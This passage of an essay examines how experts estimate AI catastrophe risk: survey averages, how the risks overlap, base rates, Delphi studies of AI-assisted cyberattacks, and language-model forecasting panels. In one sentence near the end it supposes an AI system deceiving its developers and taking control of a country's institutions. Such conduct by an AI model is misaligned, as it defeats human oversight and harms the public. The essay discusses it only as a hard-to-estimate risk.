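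| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the averages might differ with another sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the risk itself is. An average can also be far from the typical opinion. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and caution that the figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also note that the panellists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with good track records.

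The answer format may have raised the lowest figures. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five boxes might put 20 in each, giving catastrophe a 20% chance. Even assuming pragmatic efforts, all 24 risks received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. One of them was harm to AI systems themselves, which fit none of the ten areas of harm on the scale and which experts said was hard to rate.

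### What counts as a catastrophe

The scale defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm of another kind. Comparable harms included power cuts across several countries, the end of democracy worldwide, and civil wars caused by a breakdown of trust.

Some of these outcomes are much worse than others. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would equal a loss of about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues accept that the harms at each level may not be equally severe. But a newspaper reader who sees "a 21% chance of catastrophe" will probably imagine mass death, while the expert who gave the figure may have been thinking of an expensive cyberattack.

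The scale also doesn't specify whether the losses must come from a single disaster. One expert wrote that even with sensible precautions, it would be a struggle to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that adds up to $100 billion without any event that people would call a catastrophe. The scale also has a gap. The organisers raised the threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial showed that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But the level below "catastrophic" ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

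A reviewer in 2030 will have trouble scoring many of these estimates. The reviewer should be able to count deaths, but would also have to decide whether trust had broken down globally and whether AI was the reason.

### How much the risks overlap

The experts gave eighteen risks a chance of at least 10% each, but they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. The figures do not necessarily make a catastrophe almost certain, because that chance depends heavily on how the risks are related. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) relays the researchers' warning against combining the figures into a single number.

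Suppose that 18 risks have a 10% chance each and the other six have a 5% chance. These are cautious figures, since the 5% comes from the scenario with pragmatic efforts, and the experts expected more harm without them. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe at all is

0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 0.11,

so the chance of at least one is 89%. If the risks overlap completely, so that the less likely catastrophes happen only when the likeliest one does, the total is little more than the highest single figure, 21.5%. Nor is 89% an upper limit. If one catastrophe made the others less likely, for example by prompting governments to shut down AI development, the total could be higher still.

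The categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Some risks also cause others. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, describes competition as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", because companies and countries in a race have reasons to neglect safety.

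A simple model shows how much a common cause could matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an unrestrained race. Every risk is four times its average level if there is a race and a quarter of it if there isn't. The average risks are still 10% and 5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 53%. The table adds a version in which the race has an even larger effect.

| Relationship between the risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
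|---|---|
| Independent | 89% |
| 4 times the average in a race, a quarter of it otherwise | 53% |
| 4.5 times the average in a race, an eighth of it otherwise | 39% |
| Complete overlap | 21.5% |

Disagreement among the experts has a similar effect. Suppose half of them would give each of the 18 larger risks a 19% chance and the other half would give each a 1% chance, for an average of 10%. If both groups consider the risks independent, the first group should put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 98%, and the second at 17%. The average of these is 57%, well below the 85% that comes from treating the panel as one person who gives each risk a 10% chance.

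However, the overlap can't be complete unless each catastrophe counts under many headings. Whether or not the risks are related, the expected number that lead to catastrophe is the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at least 18 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.05, or 2.1. If the total chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, each future with a catastrophe would have to include about ten kinds on average. A war fought with AI weapons could reasonably count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competition and failed governance, but it is hard to see it also counting as toxic content or biased decisions. The panel's separate figures therefore support a total well above 21.5%, and a reader who finds that total too high has reason to doubt them.

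Cross-impact analysis could supply some of the missing information, but with 24 risks it would require judgments about 276 pairs. Even coherent judgments about every pair would only narrow the range for the total risk.

### Base rates for losses of this size

Disasters of this size are fairly common if all causes are counted. By a rough count, ten wars, famines and epidemics since 1950 have each killed more than a million people, including the Chinese famine of 1959–61 and COVID-19. At that rate, the chance of a new one in any five years is about 50%. In the 30 years to 2024, at least six natural disasters each cost around $100 billion or more: the earthquakes at Kobe in 1995, in Sichuan in 2008 and off north-eastern Japan in 2011, and hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is 63%.

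There were no clear cases of a catastrophe caused by AI when the panel answered, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low, because only about three years had passed since the release of ChatGPT. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% per five years, the chance of three years without one was 94%. If it is 50% per five years, the chance was still 66%. The absence of a catastrophe therefore favours the lower figure by odds of only about 1.4 to 1.

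Cyberattacks are a closer comparison. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage. Suppose attacks of that size happen once a decade. If attacks ten times as costly are a tenth as common, the chance of a $100 billion attack in five years is about 5%. If they are a third as common, it is about 15%. The panel's figure of 21% is higher, but it covers weapons as well as cyberattacks, and AI is making attacks easier. A rate based on one attack is very uncertain, so this comparison shows only that the panel's figure isn't absurd.

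The large difference between disasters of any kind and disasters caused by AI points to another ambiguity in the ratings. One panellist asked whether they should measure all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. Vasco Grilo, in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI may simply have become associated with risks that already existed. The question matters because, by 2030, AI may play some part in most wars and financial crises, including those that would have happened without it.

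MIT Sloan reports that Neil Thompson, the study's senior researcher, said risks of 10% would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. Whether that comparison holds depends on which kind of catastrophe the experts meant. A 10% chance of a million deaths would surely be intolerable in those industries, but people in hurricane and earthquake zones already live with a much higher chance of a $100 billion loss.

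Other forecasts don't settle the matter. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". If the true figure were 10%, both 1% and 100% would meet that standard. They also cite tournaments whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those estimates are for a disaster that kills about 800 million people. If a disaster with 100 times as many deaths is a tenth as likely, as is roughly true of wars, 800 million deaths are about 28 times less likely than one million. Dividing the panel's possible totals of 21.5% to 89% by 28 gives 0.8% to 3%, at least twice the highest tournament figure. The remaining gap could disappear if most of the panel's catastrophes are financial.

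### Narrower questions about cyberattacks

Some researchers divide a risk into steps and ask experts about one step at a time. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes two such studies from 2025, each with two rounds. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that an attempt to develop malware would succeed with help from a language model. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without a model. To define the model's ability, the researchers showed them five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and asked them to assume, for each one, that it was the hardest the model could solve. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel to estimate a series of quantities in a ransomware scenario, where attackers lock a victim's computers and demand payment.

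These questions are much clearer than asking about a catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities", and experts know something about most of the steps from experience with ordinary attacks. But an estimate for one step covers only part of the total risk, which also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try, and how much damage each success does. Suppose that 100 groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $20 million of damage. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the total could easily be wrong by a factor of nine, which gives a range from about $22 million to $1.8 billion. If all four are wrong by a factor of three in the direction that raises the total, or all four in the direction that lowers it, the total is wrong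 by a factor of 81.

Breaking a problem into steps therefore shows which number contributes most to the uncertainty, but doesn't remove that uncertainty. It also takes a lot of work. Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. A 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts, who estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

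### Panels of language models

To reduce the cost, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with a language model that played five specialists. They tested these panels on three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents perform hacking tasks. The researchers hid one result and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results and descriptions of the agents and tasks. The table shows the results for two 2025 frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

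| Benchmark | Correlation with the true results | Average error, percentage points | Error from guessing the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

These are accurate estimates, and two open-weight models did about as well. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which agent was which. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. A negative correlation is unsurprising here, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess lowest for the best agents. A panel that recognises an agent can place it among its rivals, which is closer to filling a gap in a table than to predicting what a new system will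 do. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see, and a company assessing its most capable model yet is in the same position.

The panels were also overconfident. The ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say that readers should not treat these ranges as calibrated intervals. This is a serious weakness in risk assessment, where the upper end of the range often matters more than the best guess.

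The benchmark tests used a single round, so they could not test whether revision improves accuracy. The panels did revise their answers when Lorenz and Fritz repeated the two cybersecurity studies and an earlier one on sea-level rise, but nobody knows the true values of the quantities being estimated, so we can't tell whether the revised answers were more accurate.

In the repeated studies, the simulated panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities. They differed most on long-range projections and on counts with no natural upper limit, where the human experts were also least certain. One consistent gap in the ransomware study arose because a question left unclear which earlier steps to assume had succeeded. After the researchers clarified it, the estimates agreed. Finding such an ambiguity is valuable, and reconvening a human panel to do it would be expensive. But researchers who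 look for ambiguities only where the answers disagree will tend to increase agreement, even if the questions on which everyone agrees are just as unclear.

### Cross-impact scenarios and advice to companies

Kilian and colleagues used cross-impact analysis in 2023 to develop scenarios for AI's place in the world. According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, their scenarios formed four groups:

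- slow progress, with AI spreading among countries that have become protectionist and isolated
- moderate progress, with power moving from states to several leading AI companies
- moderate progress, with many systems of limited ability in different parts of the economy
- fast, centralised progress that begins in a non-Western country

Each group implies different dangers, so the exercise could help a government notice risks it had overlooked. It has done less well as a forecast so far. AI has progressed fast, as in the fourth group, but several American companies have led, which is closer to the second, and no group combines these two features. Later events could bring the world closer to one of the groups, but the four do not cover every likely future.

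*Risk assessment at AGI companies*, by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, reviews ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It "strongly" recommends Delphi for estimating the likelihood of key risks, and recommends cross-impact analysis less strongly. It also recommends including outside forecasters with strong records. OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before releasing GPT-4, and they predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure. Such a prediction is hard to check because we can't compare what happens after a delay with what would have happened without one.

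Another of their suggestions is much easier to check. Before training a model, a company could show experts its design, the planned data and computing power, and the dangerous abilities of similar models, then ask which of these abilities the new model will have. The company can test the finished model within months. If it recorded the forecasts each time, it would soon know whether its panel was more accurate than a simple rule, such as expecting every ability to improve at the recent rate.

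The evidence for the advice is thinner than the word "strongly" suggests. Koessler and Schuett cite only Rowe and Wright's review, which covers short-range forecasts, and Parente's panel on mental health care, and say there seems to be no other study of long-range accuracy. The 1964 RAND forecasts and the Japanese surveys provide much more evidence, and it is less favourable. Koessler and Schuett also warn that cross-impact simulations concentrate on likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes. They say that the techniques they review are not enough on their own, and that companies should also test models directly for dangerous abilities and examine whether their safeguards would work.

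### Events without precedent

Forecasters earn good records mostly on questions about elections, prices and wars, so it is unclear how much those records help in predicting an AI catastrophe. One reason is that a forecaster could have an excellent record while being wrong about small probabilities by a factor of about eight. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were 3% for AI experts and 0.4% for superforecasters. If the true chance of such events is 3%, someone who always says 0.4% has an expected Brier score only (0.03 − 0.004)², or 0.0007, worse than someone who always says 3%. The gap between elite and ordinary forecasters in the intelligence tournament was dozens of times larger, even after adjusting for that tournament's different scoring scale.

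It would also take a long time to learn which group was right. Each time a comparable event fails to happen, the evidence shifts towards the lower estimate by a factor of 0.996/0.97, or 1.027. It would take about 114 independent non-events in a row to favour that estimate by 20 to 1. There are not 114 technologies that might plausibly cause human extinction, and if one did, nobody would be left to record the result.

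The problem remains even with far more data, as in nuclear power. American power reactors have run for roughly 3,500 reactor-years since the 1990 assessment without a meltdown. That outcome was 97% likely if the true rate is one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and still 70% likely if it is one in 10,000. But many of the failures that could cause a new kind of reactor accident have happened before, so engineers can combine records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail into an estimate for a whole plant.

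Ordinary evidence is therefore more useful for some AI risks than for others. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital consists largely of familiar steps, which experts can estimate from past attacks. There is much less evidence about the abilities and motives an AI system would need to deceive its developers and take control of a country's institutions. A single category such as "dangerous capabilities" includes both risks.

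Averaging, discussion and asking for ranges should still help with either kind. Choosing or weighting people by their past performance is less dependable, because doing so assumes that the new question requires the skill they have already shown. In the persuasion tournament, a good short-range record didn't indicate which estimate of long-term risk to trust.

There is also no reliable way to correct risk estimates for bias. Superforecasters greatly underestimated AI's test scores, but this doesn't show that their estimates of AI risk are too low, because a system can become capable sooner than expected without becoming harmful. Experts who work on a danger may exaggerate it.

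### When there is no better source

A company that releases a powerful model has in effect judged the risk acceptable, whether or not anyone has written down a probability. The best argument for a structured estimate is that the alternative is usually an unstructured one, made by a few people who may profit from the release. When an estimate is written down with its reasons, others can find and dispute its weak steps, and can later check whether the company ignored a warning.

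An estimate often doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. If it costs $50 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. If a panel says 10% when the true figure is 1%, the decision will still be right. If the precaution costs $3 billion, the break-even point is 6%, and the same error would lead to the wrong decision. An organiser can work out the break-even point before consulting the panel, then ask whether the risk is above or below it. If nearly all the experts give the same answer, for different reasons, a more exact number would add little.

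This calculation requires an estimate of what a specific precaution would achieve. The study of 272 experts can't provide one, because the organisers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" efforts brief. Some experts may have imagined voluntary testing by companies, and others strict laws. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore reflects a belief that some precaution would help, but doesn't show which one. A panel that compared two specific policies, such as releasing a model now or after three months of outside testing, would be more useful to a decision-maker, even if its probabilities were equally uncertain.
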